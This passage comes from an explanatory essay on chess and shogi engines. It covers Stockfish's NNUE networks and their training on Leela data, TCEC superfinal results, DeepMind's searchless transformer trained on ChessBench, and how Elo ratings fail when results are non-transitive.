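| 10 seconds plus 0.1 a move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193, 27,264, 8,543 | 93 ± 2 |
| 20 seconds plus 0.2 a move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756, 24,567, 2,677 | 89 ± 2 |

Isozaki's prediction was very close. These tests are also much more precise than a TCEC superfinal, although the games were far faster.

NNUE gained those points even though it slowed Stockfish from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. By hippke's estimate, halving an engine's speed lowers its rating by about 70 points in the normal range. If that applied here, the network's better evaluation was worth roughly 160 points at an equal number of positions, and the slower search offset almost half of that gain.

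The first version used the network except when one side was far ahead in material. In those positions, Stockfish used its hand-written evaluation, which was faster and good enough. This made the engine up to 10% faster and added about 20 points.

Stockfish 12 came out in September 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the gain over version 11 at about 130 Elo points, which includes other improvements made that year as well as the neural evaluation. One early user thought the new version had fixed nearly all of Stockfish's major blind spots, such as weak pawn structures. Leela had often outplayed earlier versions in such positions.

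### Learning from search, and then from Leela

To train the first networks, Stockfish searched millions of positions to a moderate depth with its hand-written evaluation, and the networks learned to predict the resulting scores. This is amortised planning, as in AlphaGo Zero, but the training scores came from an alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation. At the end of each line, the network estimates what a further search would have found, which is why *Chess AI* (2021) calls NNUE a "search depth multiplier".

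The improved engine could then produce better training scores for the next network. Creating the data took by far the most computation, since each score required thousands of evaluations.

For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the Leela project gave the developers billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and they added these to the training data alongside billions that Stockfish had evaluated. Gary Linscott, who had led the Leela project, helped start a new training program that could produce a good network in a couple of hours on a graphics card.

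The main changes to the evaluation since 2020 were:

| Version | Year | Change to the evaluation | Reported gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2020 | NNUE added | about 130 Elo |
| 13 | 2021 | Network retrained on billions of positions | at least 35 Elo |
| 14 | 2021 | Larger network, partly trained on Leela's evaluations | four game pairs won for each one lost |
| 16.1 | 2024 | Hand-written evaluation removed, second network added | up to 27 Elo |
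| 18 | 2026 | New inputs for threatened pieces, over 100 billion positions of Leela data | up to 46 Elo |
| 19 | 2026 | New inputs for pairs of pawns, second network removed | up to 44 Elo |

Each gain covers the whole release, including changes to the search, so the table doesn't show how much Leela's data contributed. "Up to" means the gain was smaller under some test conditions.

The developers deleted the hand-written evaluation from the code in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. A person can still follow the lines Stockfish searches, but the score at the end of a line no longer breaks down into named terms such as king safety or pawn structure.

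Version 16.1 also added a small second network to evaluate positions that one side was clearly winning. In 2020, the hand-written evaluation had handled those positions. The developers removed the second network in version 19 because it had misjudged some of them.

The main network grew almost entirely in its first layer, which takes little computation to update. In Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a source file from one of the later versions, this layer produces 3,072 sums for each king, up from 256 in the original network. The next two layers have 15 and 32 outputs, compared with 32 each originally.

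By 2026, Leela's evaluations had become central to training Stockfish's network. The release notes for Stockfish 19 describe hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. Leela's networks were trained on games played with Monte Carlo tree search. Stockfish's evaluation therefore contains the results of Leela's searches, compressed first into a large network and then into a much smaller one that Stockfish can run millions of times a second.

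Stockfish also has a learned evaluation, and much of what it learned came from Leela, so it is misleading to treat Stockfish's later victories over Leela as victories of search over learned intuition. Any comparison of the computation behind the two engines would also have to count Leela's training towards Stockfish's total.

On the fastest machines, Stockfish 18 still searches more than 500 million positions a second. When the search shows that the network's evaluation of certain patterns is wrong, the engine adjusts its scores for similar positions during the game. The developers report that this and other changes made version 18 much better at evaluating fortresses, another of Stockfish's old weaknesses against Leela.

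### Superfinals 19 to 29

Chessdom lists the wins, draws and losses for every superfinal that Stockfish has won. The scores and Elo leads below follow from those numbers:

| Season | Ended | Opponent | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | October 2020 | Leela | 18, 73, 9 | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Leela | 14, 78, 8 | 53–47 | 21 |
| 21 | August 2021 | Leela | 19, 74, 7 | 56–44 | 42 |
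| 22 | April 2022 | Komodo Dragon | 28, 63, 9 | 59.5–40.5 | 67 |
| 23 | November 2022 | Leela | 27, 63, 10 | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 24 | April 2023 | Leela | 20, 64, 16 | 52–48 | 14 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela | 27, 50, 23 | 52–48 | 14 |
| 26 | June 2024 | Leela | 31, 52, 17 | 57–43 | 49 |
| 27 | January 2025 | Leela | 35, 47, 18 | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5–42.5 | 53 |
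| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 59–41 | 63 |

NNUE made surprisingly little difference to Stockfish's first result against Leela. Stockfish had won the Season 18 superfinal 53.5–46.5 with its hand-written evaluation, and with NNUE it scored 54.5, only one point more. If the gain of about 90 Elo points from the fast tests had carried over in full, it would have scored about 66. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even allowing for the margins of error in both matches.

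Some of the difference probably came from Leela's newer network. The tests also measured Stockfish against its own older version in games of about a minute or less. A better evaluation may help less in games of several hours, where a deeper search can make up for more of the old evaluation's mistakes.

The nine matches against Leela give a much clearer result when combined. Stockfish won 227 games, drew 544 and lost 129, for a score of 499–401. That implies a lead of 38 Elo points, plausibly between 24 and 52. In the four matches before NNUE, Leela had been 3 points ahead, with a margin of error of 18, so Stockfish clearly gained on Leela after 2020. Both engines and their hardware kept changing, so the matches can't show how much of the gain came from NNUE, but it is the most obvious cause.

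Stockfish was never so far ahead that it was almost certain to win a given match. Its leads in the Season 24 and 25 finals were well within the margin of error.

The number of draws fell from 73 in Season 19 to 36 in Season 29, mainly because the organisers chose more lopsided openings. The African Chess Confederation reports that the Season 23 match began with an opening so one-sided that each engine won with the favoured colour. More decisive games don't necessarily mean a wider gap between the engines. Leela's wins rose from nine in Season 19 to 21 in Season 28, although it lost the Season 28 match by a larger margin.

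In Season 22, Stockfish lost nine games to Komodo Dragon but no game pairs, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points*. Komodo Dragon was a version of Komodo with its own NNUE, so this was the first superfinal between two NNUE engines.

Stockfish has been less dominant in TCEC's shorter events. Komodo Dragon won both 2021 Swiss tournaments, in which each engine plays only some of the others. Leela won the knockout cup in January 2023 and two Swiss tournaments in 2024. The Season 30 superfinal had not finished by early December 2026, but Stockfish beat Leela in the cup final that November by five wins to four, with 15 draws.

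### Reckless and the spread of NNUE

In Season 29, Leela failed to reach the superfinal. Reckless, a new engine by Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors, took its place. Reckless also uses alpha-beta search and an NNUE. It had finished 22nd in its first TCEC event, a Swiss tournament in 2025, and eighth in the next one.

Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that Stockfish won the Premier Division with 35 points from 56 games, ahead of Reckless with 34 and Leela with 31. Reckless won 14 game pairs, ten of them against the bottom three engines. It lost to Stockfish 4.5–3.5, while Leela scored 50% against Stockfish.

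The superfinal was less close. Reckless scored 41 points, and in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) pointed out that Leela had scored more in every superfinal it had lost since Season 23. Leela's lowest score in those matches was 41.5, only half a point more than Reckless's. Reckless qualified by scoring more points against the whole field, which doesn't establish that it was a stronger opponent for Stockfish than Leela.

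Seven of the eight engines in that division combined alpha-beta search with an NNUE; Leela was the exception. The gap between the engines had been shrinking. After Season 28, Chessdom noted that three engines used to dominate the division, but at least six could now compete for a place in the next superfinal.

NNUE's popularity reflects its ease of use as well as its strength. An NNUE engine runs on any modern computer, and programmers can easily add the network code to an existing alpha-beta engine. Stockfish's code and Leela's training data are also free to use. Many more people have therefore worked on NNUE engines than on engines that use large networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which gives the NNUE approach more chances to produce a champion.

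### The shogi championships

Shogi is a second test of the same designs, and it should suit large networks better. Players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so a position usually has many more legal moves than in chess. Deep search therefore takes more computation, and good judgement about which moves to examine should help more.

Nasu's NNUE program made its debut at the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2018, but Hefeweizen won that year. YaneuraOu took the title in 2019 using an NNUE, as did the runner-up, Kristallweizen. The next two champions, Suisho in 2020 and elmo in 2021, both used YaneuraOu's alpha-beta search.

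Then dlshogi, entered as "dlshogi with HEROZ" in partnership with a Japanese AI company, won in 2022 and 2023. Like AlphaZero, it uses a large network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, and it runs on graphics cards. Alpha-beta engines won the other three championships from 2019 to 2023. In TCEC, no engine of dlshogi's kind won a superfinal after April 2020.

Yet another program, Hisui, won the most recent championship, in May 2026. Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players* describes it as a first-time entrant that beat a field of 55 programs. AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026), which spells the name "Hyocho", says Yuhei Omori, an engineer at HEROZ, developed it. dlshogi came third.

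These results only weakly support the idea that large networks are more competitive in shogi. Each of the eight finalists plays the others once, for a total of only seven games, compared with 100 in a TCEC superfinal. YaneuraOu and elmo each became champion with five wins and a draw.

The final also has no return games with the sides reversed, and moving first has become a large advantage. In 2026, the player who moved first scored 83.9% in the final league, or 23.5 points from 28 games. At that rate, an average finalist would score about 3.8 points if it moved first in four of its seven games, and about 3.2 if it moved first in three. The title often depends on a single game, so that difference could easily decide it.

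Hardware is another problem, because teams choose their own. Hefeweizen ran on five large cloud servers and a laptop. The 2012 champion used 797 computers. Teams can also combine several engines. Akara, which beat a women's shogi champion in 2010, ran four engines and played the move that received the most votes. A title can therefore depend as much on a team's budget or how it combines engines as on the design of any one evaluation.

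## Chess networks that play without search

Tournament engines combine their networks with search, so their results can't show how strong the networks are alone. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in chess with a network trained to reproduce the results of Stockfish's searches.

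### ChessBench and the DeepMind network

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess site, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. They published the resulting 15.3 billion scored moves, from about 530 million positions, as ChessBench. Scoring the moves would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

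They converted Stockfish's scores into winning chances with a formula from Lichess:

winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.368 × score in pawns))

A lead of one pawn becomes 59%, and a lead of three becomes 75%. The team then trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict these percentages. The largest had 270 million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It chooses a move in four steps:

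1. The program lists the legal moves, usually about 30.
2. For each move, the network takes in the current position and the move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%.
3. The program averages the intervals, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gave a 70% probability to a winning chance of 60% and a 30% probability to one of 50%, the move's value would be 57%.
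4. The program plays the move with the highest value.

This is amortised planning, because Stockfish did the searching before the network played any games. The network can't simply have memorised the answers, since almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data.

Scoring every legal move is a one-ply comparison, much like the one TD-Gammon made in backgammon. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes playing by values as "emulating a search of depth 1". This still counts as searchless play because the program builds no tree and never examines the opponent's replies. But the program has to run its network about 30 times per move, while a program that plays a policy network's top choice runs the network once.

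### Network size and training data

| Player | Rating in DeepMind's tournament | Lichess rating against bots | Lichess rating against humans | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | not tested | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | not tested | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | not tested | 99.8% |

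The puzzles were 10,000 positions from Lichess, and a player had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.3% of the starting positions were in the training data.

Larger networks played better, but the last doubling in size added only 40 points. Training on more games also helped. With only 10,000 games, the larger networks began to memorise their data.

In smaller tests, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The two-layer network solved 55% of the puzzles and the four-layer network solved 41%, while those with eight, 16 or 32 layers all solved about 80%. A network calculates one layer after another, so some minimum number of successive steps seems necessary. Giving Stockfish ten times longer to score each move made no clear difference.

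The type of training data mattered too. A network trained only on Stockfish's best move in each position was 492 points weaker than one trained on scores for every move from the same games. Much of that gap came from the amount of data, because each position supplies about 30 scores but only one best move. The gap was 252 points when the networks trained on equal numbers of examples.

### Why the rating was higher against humans

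The largest network's rating of 2895 came from blitz games, which last only a few minutes. It was 596 points higher than the same network's rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network was bad at finishing won games.
- Humans and bots on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.
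- The network made occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably. Strong players who reviewed its games found that a single blunder explained most of its losses to bots.

The experiments don't separate these effects, but the different rating scales must explain a good part of the gap. Stockfish, which labelled the training data and was 412 points stronger than the network in DeepMind's own tournament, was rated only 2713 against bots. An engine that strong would surely have been rated far higher against humans.

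DeepMind described the network's play as grandmaster level, which some readers doubted. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from the International Chess Federation, and online ratings tend to be higher. Lichess also doesn't pair bots with people automatically, so the network played only people who had chosen to challenge a bot. One of the developers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against people of all levels. The main critic accepted this, although the results were unpublished.

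Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, still prefer the word "master", because nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. Apart from online blitz, the only record they know of is a match in which a Leela network without search beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Slower games would probably favour the human, because the human could use the extra time to calculate and the network would play the same moves as in a fast game.

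### Repetition and unfinished wins

DeepMind's network needed help with two problems, both of which a search would normally handle.

The first problem was repetition. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input describes only the current position. The developers added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. This prevents an immediate draw, but the network still can't detect a forced repetition in advance.

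The second problem was finishing won games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so mate in three scored the same as mate in five. The network also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could keep switching between winning plans until the game was drawn or it made a mistake.

The developers solved this by having the program consult Stockfish. When the network's top five moves all had values above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The 2895 rating therefore belongs to a program that reached winning positions without Stockfish but used some search to avoid losing its advantage.

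### Leela's networks without search

DeepMind also tested an older type of Leela network in its tournament. Leela's policy network alone reached a rating of 2292, about the same as DeepMind's largest network. It used one pass per move, compared with about 30 for DeepMind's network. When the program compared Leela's values for all legal moves, it reached 2418.

By then, the Leela project had stronger networks. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes a test on 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles. When the networks chose moves by comparing position values, the latest Leela networks solved clearly more puzzles than DeepMind's. The newest, BT4, solved more than DeepMind's even when it used only its policy. The comparison is approximate because the project used its own sample of puzzles and took DeepMind's results from a published chart.

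The newer Leela networks were also transformers, but their design was adapted to chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that the older convolutional networks passed information only between neighbouring squares at each step, so information needed at least seven steps to travel between opposite corners, although a bishop can cross the board in one move. A transformer can connect any two squares directly, and the Leela team added a component that adjusts these connections to the position. BT4's policy was 270 Elo points stronger than that of the best convolutional network, with about 40% less computation.

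Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared the different networks in one tournament, using DeepMind's rating of 2299 as the reference point:

| Network | Method | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, transformer | policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela, transformer | comparing values | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela, convolutional | policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
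| Leela, convolutional | comparing values | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | comparing values | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

The margins of error are just under 40 points for most of these ratings. Leela's transformer, using its policy alone, was rated 75 points higher than DeepMind's network and used about a 56th of the computation. DeepMind deliberately used a general-purpose design because it wanted to test how well a network could imitate a search, not to build the best chess player. Comparing values added 92 points to Leela's transformer and 72 to its convolutional network, but took 20 times as much computation.

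The better network also made Leela stronger when it used its full search, but the gain was smaller. The transformer's policy was 278 points stronger than the convolutional one without search, while Monroe and colleagues measured a gain of a little over 100 points with it. Search can correct some of a weaker network's mistakes, and draws between strong engines also shrink the difference.

### How much search adds to the same network

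Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network through self-play and tested it with different amounts of Monte Carlo tree search. The network had 6.3 million parameters and took two and a half days to train on eight graphics cards. Its opponent was Stockfish 13, limited to a fixed number of nodes per move:

| Rounds of search per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row | Stockfish's nodes in the closest match |
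|---|---|---|---|
| none, policy only | 1,658 | – | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 200,000 |

Each rating comes from a 100-game match and has a margin of error of about 50 points. The first 100 rounds of search added as much to the rating as the next 99,900. Beyond 100 rounds, each doubling of the number of rounds added about 80 points on average, but the gain fell from 141 points per doubling to 41. Part of that decline may have occurred because, in its largest searches, the program explored up to 16 lines at once to save time, so it sometimes chose a line before it had the results of the others.

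Other networks show a similar pattern. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* puts an older Leela network's rating above 2200 with one node per move and at around 3000 with 100 nodes. The rating nearly stops rising beyond 10,000 nodes. In DeepMind's tournament, 400 rounds of search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's, which was already much stronger without search.

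Search adds even more strength in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that 512 rounds of search made KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, 1,762 rating points stronger than its network alone. KataGo's rating also rose by a roughly constant amount each time the amount of search doubled, regardless of the network's strength. The curve is flatter in chess, probably in part because more top-level games end in draws.

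### Chess960

Chess960, or Fischer Random chess, is a variant with a shuffled back row and otherwise almost the same rules, so it tests whether a network can play well in positions unlike those it trained on. An engine that searches can still calculate from the new position.

Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network had a Lichess rating against bots of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. The drop is 515 points, but Lichess rates the two games separately, so the scales may differ.

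Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the play of DeepMind's largest network drops "closer to amateur level" in Chess960, but they didn't measure its play. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from a network's internal numbers. They trained the probes on ordinary chess positions to recognise six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre, and then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions.

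The paper reports that accuracy fell by 10–20% and concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns. Its table shows smaller drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. The probes were also not trained on Chess960 positions, so some of the drop may reflect the probes' limitations rather than the network's. The result is weak evidence about how the network plays.

The best test of play comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench to predict Stockfish's best move, then had it play against five weakened versions of Stockfish:

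| Player | Relative rating in ordinary chess | Relative rating in Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| Transformer | 88 | −110 |

The transformer fell from third place to fifth and lost about 240 points relative to the average of the five Stockfish versions. This is a fairer measure than the Lichess ratings because the opponents were the same in both games. It doesn't give the exact drop for DeepMind's network, which was trained differently and was much stronger.

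Although nothing prevented the transformer from choosing an illegal move, 99.4% of its moves in Chess960 were still legal. On Lichess, where it played humans as well as bots, its rating was about the same in both games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces makes them weaker too.

### What amortised planning keeps and loses

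Amortised planning keeps much of a search's general judgement but is less precise, especially in long forced sequences. DeepMind's largest network was 412 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from, so it would score about 9% of the points in a match between them.

Miłosz and colleagues measured the loss of precision by testing a Leela transformer on forced checkmates of different lengths. The network had to find a winning move at every step:

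| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances to go wrong, but the individual moves also get harder. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as the other mate-in-four puzzles, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same calculation gives 94% for the first move of a mate in three.

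When the network's first choice in a puzzle was wrong, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. This helps explain why a small search adds so much strength. The right move is usually among the network's top few, so the search only has to check those.

Miłosz and colleagues recovered little of what the network had lost by training it further. Self-play without search added at most about 17 Elo points (±8). Training directly on puzzle solutions raised the network's score on new puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, but made it 258 points weaker in full games. Puzzle scores are therefore an unreliable guide to playing strength, including in the comparisons between Leela's and DeepMind's networks.

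A network can also recognise some positions that a deep search misjudges. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress against Stockfish and drew. In a single pass, their largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 93% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and still evaluated the position as 7 pawns in its own favour. Its evaluation then stayed above 3 pawns for more than 100 moves.

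## Ratings when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

An Elo rating gives each player a single number, which works only if players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones. Sometimes A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. No set of Elo ratings can represent this pattern, which is called non-transitivity.

### How a cycle disappears from the ratings

Suppose three engines play 100-game matches in which A beats B 70–30, B beats C 70–30, and C beats A 70–30. Taken alone, a 70–30 win implies a lead of about 147 Elo points. The first two results therefore imply that A is 294 points above C and should score about 84% against it, but A scores 30%.

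Each engine has 100 points from 200 games, so the best-fitting ratings are equal. They predict a 50–50 score in all three matches, and each prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points. Someone who saw only the rating list would think the engines were interchangeable.

*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) uses a theorem that splits any table of advantages into a part that rating differences can express and a part that consists purely of cycles. A player's rating in the first part is its average advantage over all players, counting zero against itself. A's advantages are 0, +147 and −147, which average zero. B's and C's also average zero, so this example has only the cyclic part.

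### How BayesElo and Ordo fit a whole table

The original Elo system updates ratings after every game, which suits human players because their strength changes. A single version of an engine stays the same, so the people who run rating lists can calculate its rating from all its games together, regardless of their order.

Two programs are popular for this. BayesElo, by Rémi Coulom, finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable, allowing for draws and for White's advantage. It also adds a few imaginary draws, so that an engine with only a handful of games doesn't get an extreme rating. Ordo, by Miguel Ballicora, looks for ratings at which every engine's expected total equals its actual total:

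Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × sᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × E(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of games between engines i and j, sᵢⱼ is i's average score in them, and E is the Elo formula for the expected score. Hamilton and colleagues prove that, for games without draws, exactly one set of ratings satisfies this condition, even when the results contain cycles, as long as a chain of games connects all the players.

If the Elo model were exactly right, both sides would agree for each opponent separately, and the number of games against each one wouldn't matter. With a cycle they can't all agree, so the ratings fit the most frequent pairings best. These are the ratings for the three engines under four schedules, with the average set to zero:

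| Games played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in each pairing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 A–B, 100 B–C, 10 C–A | +109 | 0 | −109 |
| 100 A–B, 100 B–C | +147 | 0 | −147 |
| 100 B–C, 100 C–A | −147 | +147 | 0 |

The engines are the same in every row, but A can come first or last depending on which opponents it plays. In the second row, A is rated 218 points above C, even though C beats it 70–30.

Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever differences between ratings can't reproduce the true chances of winning, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. This can happen without a cycle. For example, two engines might be evenly matched while one is better at beating weak opponents. Its rating lead would then depend on how many weak opponents the two engines play.

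### What rating lists and tournaments do about it

Rating lists include many opponents, which makes any single pairing less important. CCRL, which uses BayesElo, has thousands of games for each of the top engines. In a pool that large, an unusual weakness against one opponent lowers an engine's rating only a little. But the rating still depends on which engines are in the pool. If nearly all the others combine alpha-beta search with an NNUE, the list mostly measures how well an engine plays against that design.

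TCEC ranks engines by total score in its leagues but decides the title in a head-to-head superfinal. According to Lichess, if the superfinal is drawn, the engines play 16 rapid games, then eight blitz games if they are still level.

For engines level on points in a league, TCEC's rules from one earlier season apply these tie-breaks in order:

1. An engine that has crashed ranks below one that hasn't.
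2. The engine with the better score in the games between them goes ahead.
3. The engine with more wins goes ahead, then the one with more wins as Black.
4. The last criterion is the Sonneborn-Berger score, which gives more credit for points taken from opponents who finished high in the table.

Head-to-head results therefore matter only between engines with the same total. An engine that finishes half a point behind a rival ranks below it even if it beat that rival, and Stockfish missed the superfinal in 2017 for this reason.

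### Stockfish in Season 10

Eight engines played each other four times in the second stage of TCEC's tenth season. Stockfish was the only one that didn't lose a game, but it finished third and missed the superfinal by half a point. The full table in the Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 10* shows where the leaders scored their points:

| Opponents | Games | Houdini | Komodo | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
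| The other two leaders | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Chiron | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| The other four engines | 16 | 11 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Total | 28 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18 |

Stockfish had the best score against its main rivals. It beat Komodo 2.5–1.5 and drew 2–2 with Houdini, which also drew 2–2 with Komodo. It missed the final because it drew all four games with Chiron, which finished fifth.

The table contains no cycles. If the engines are listed in the order Stockfish, Houdini, Komodo, Fire, Chiron, Ginkgo, Andscacs and Booot, the higher-listed engine won or drew the mini-match in all 28 pairings.

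In *TCEC10*, Haworth and Hernandez (2018) suggest that Stockfish's contempt setting caused its problem with weaker engines. Contempt makes an engine treat a draw as slightly bad, so it takes risks to beat a weaker opponent. The developers could change the setting only between stages, and it may have overrated Chiron by treating it as Stockfish's equal. Robert Houdart, Houdini's author, thought Houdini didn't need the setting because it valued mobile pieces more highly and so already played as if it had contempt.

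Luck alone could explain the half point, though. A third of the games in that stage were decisive, so an engine's total over 28 games would typically vary by about 1.5 points by chance. If Stockfish had won one more game against anyone except Houdini or Komodo, it would have finished first.

The same season also shows how easily small samples produce cycles. In the first stage, where each pair of engines played only once, Fizbo beat Fire, Fire beat Booot and Booot beat Fizbo. Fizbo and Fire played four more games in the rapid and blitz events that December, and Fizbo lost three and drew one.

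When three equally strong players each play one decisive game against each other, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle occurs a quarter of the time. A 24-engine tournament has 2,024 groups of three, so some cycles are almost inevitable even if every engine has a fixed strength and the stronger engine is always more likely to win.

Combining results from different events can also create a false cycle. Houdini beat Komodo 53–47 in the superfinal, Komodo beat Stockfish 1.5–0.5 in the blitz event, and Stockfish beat Houdini 1.5–0.5 in the same blitz event. The two blitz results come from two-game matches with a few minutes per side. The superfinal used a different version of Komodo, which ran slowly because its developers had compiled it badly.

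### Leela and Reckless in Season 29

The 2026 result looks more like a cycle. Reckless finished ahead of Leela in the Season 29 Premier Division, by 34 points to 31, even though Reckless lost to Stockfish 4.5–3.5 and Leela reportedly scored 50% against Stockfish.

Each pair of engines played eight games, so Leela's 50% against Stockfish means 4–4. A strict cycle would need Leela to beat Stockfish, so a level score can't be part of one. The score was also close to what earlier results predicted. At Leela's scoring rate in the Season 28 superfinal, its expected score from eight games would be 3.4 points. The 50% figure comes from a forum comment, and Blass disregarded the result in a reply because there were so few games.

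At least half of Reckless's three-point lead over Leela came from beating weaker engines more often. Chessdom reports that Reckless won one of its four game pairs against Leela, so it scored at most 5 points out of 8 in that mini-match (2 from the pair it won and 1 from each of the others). Given the totals, Reckless must have taken at least 25.5 of the 40 points available against the bottom five engines, and Leela at most 24.

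This has happened to Leela several times. It missed the TCEC Season 16 superfinal without losing a game, and in Season 22 it finished three points behind Komodo Dragon, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Season 22 Premier Division*. In a 2018 Chess.com championship, Leela came closer to beating Stockfish than any other engine in that stage, losing 5.5–4.5, but it also lost two games to the last-placed engine. Houdini reached that championship's final after losing 7.5–2.5 to Stockfish, as Chess.com's *Stockfish, Houdini Battle For Computer Chess Championship; Komodo vs Lc0 For 3rd* reports.

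That pattern is too consistent to be entirely luck. A large network that is hard to beat but wins relatively few games tends to do better in matches against the best engines than in a league. This difference doesn't involve a cycle, but a single rating still doesn't show it.

The engines in a final may also differ from the versions that qualified. Both teams updated their programs between the division and the superfinal, and the organisers had to restart the match because Reckless was running too slowly. According to posts in the forum thread *TCEC S29 division P started* (Matovic, 2026), Stockfish won five of the first seven game pairs before the restart and two of the first seven after it, losing none in either set.

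### Adding a cyclic term

Where real cycles exist, a rating system can represent them by giving each player more than one number. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, keep the ordinary rating r and add two coordinates, x and y:

chance that i beats j = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. One unit of r equals about 174 ordinary Elo points. The new term changes sign when i and j swap places, so the two players' chances still add up to 100%.

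This term can describe the 70–30 cycle exactly. Give all three engines the same rating and place them at equal distances around a circle:

| Engine | r | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.49 | 0.86 |
| C | 0 | −0.49 | −0.86 |

For A against B, the cyclic term is 0.99 × 0.86 − 0 × (−0.49) = 0.85, and σ(0.85) is 70%. The same calculation gives B 70% against C, and C 70% against A.

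Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on results that DeepMind had published with the original AlphaGo. The results included a cycle between three programs: a version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network, another that relied on its policy network, and Zen, a commercial Go program.

| Match | Actual score | Elo's prediction | Prediction with the cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
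| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 54% |

Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches, while the extended system predicted all three correctly. The example is relevant to learned intuition and search because two of the programs were the same system with different parts removed. This gave them different weaknesses, which the third program could exploit to different degrees.

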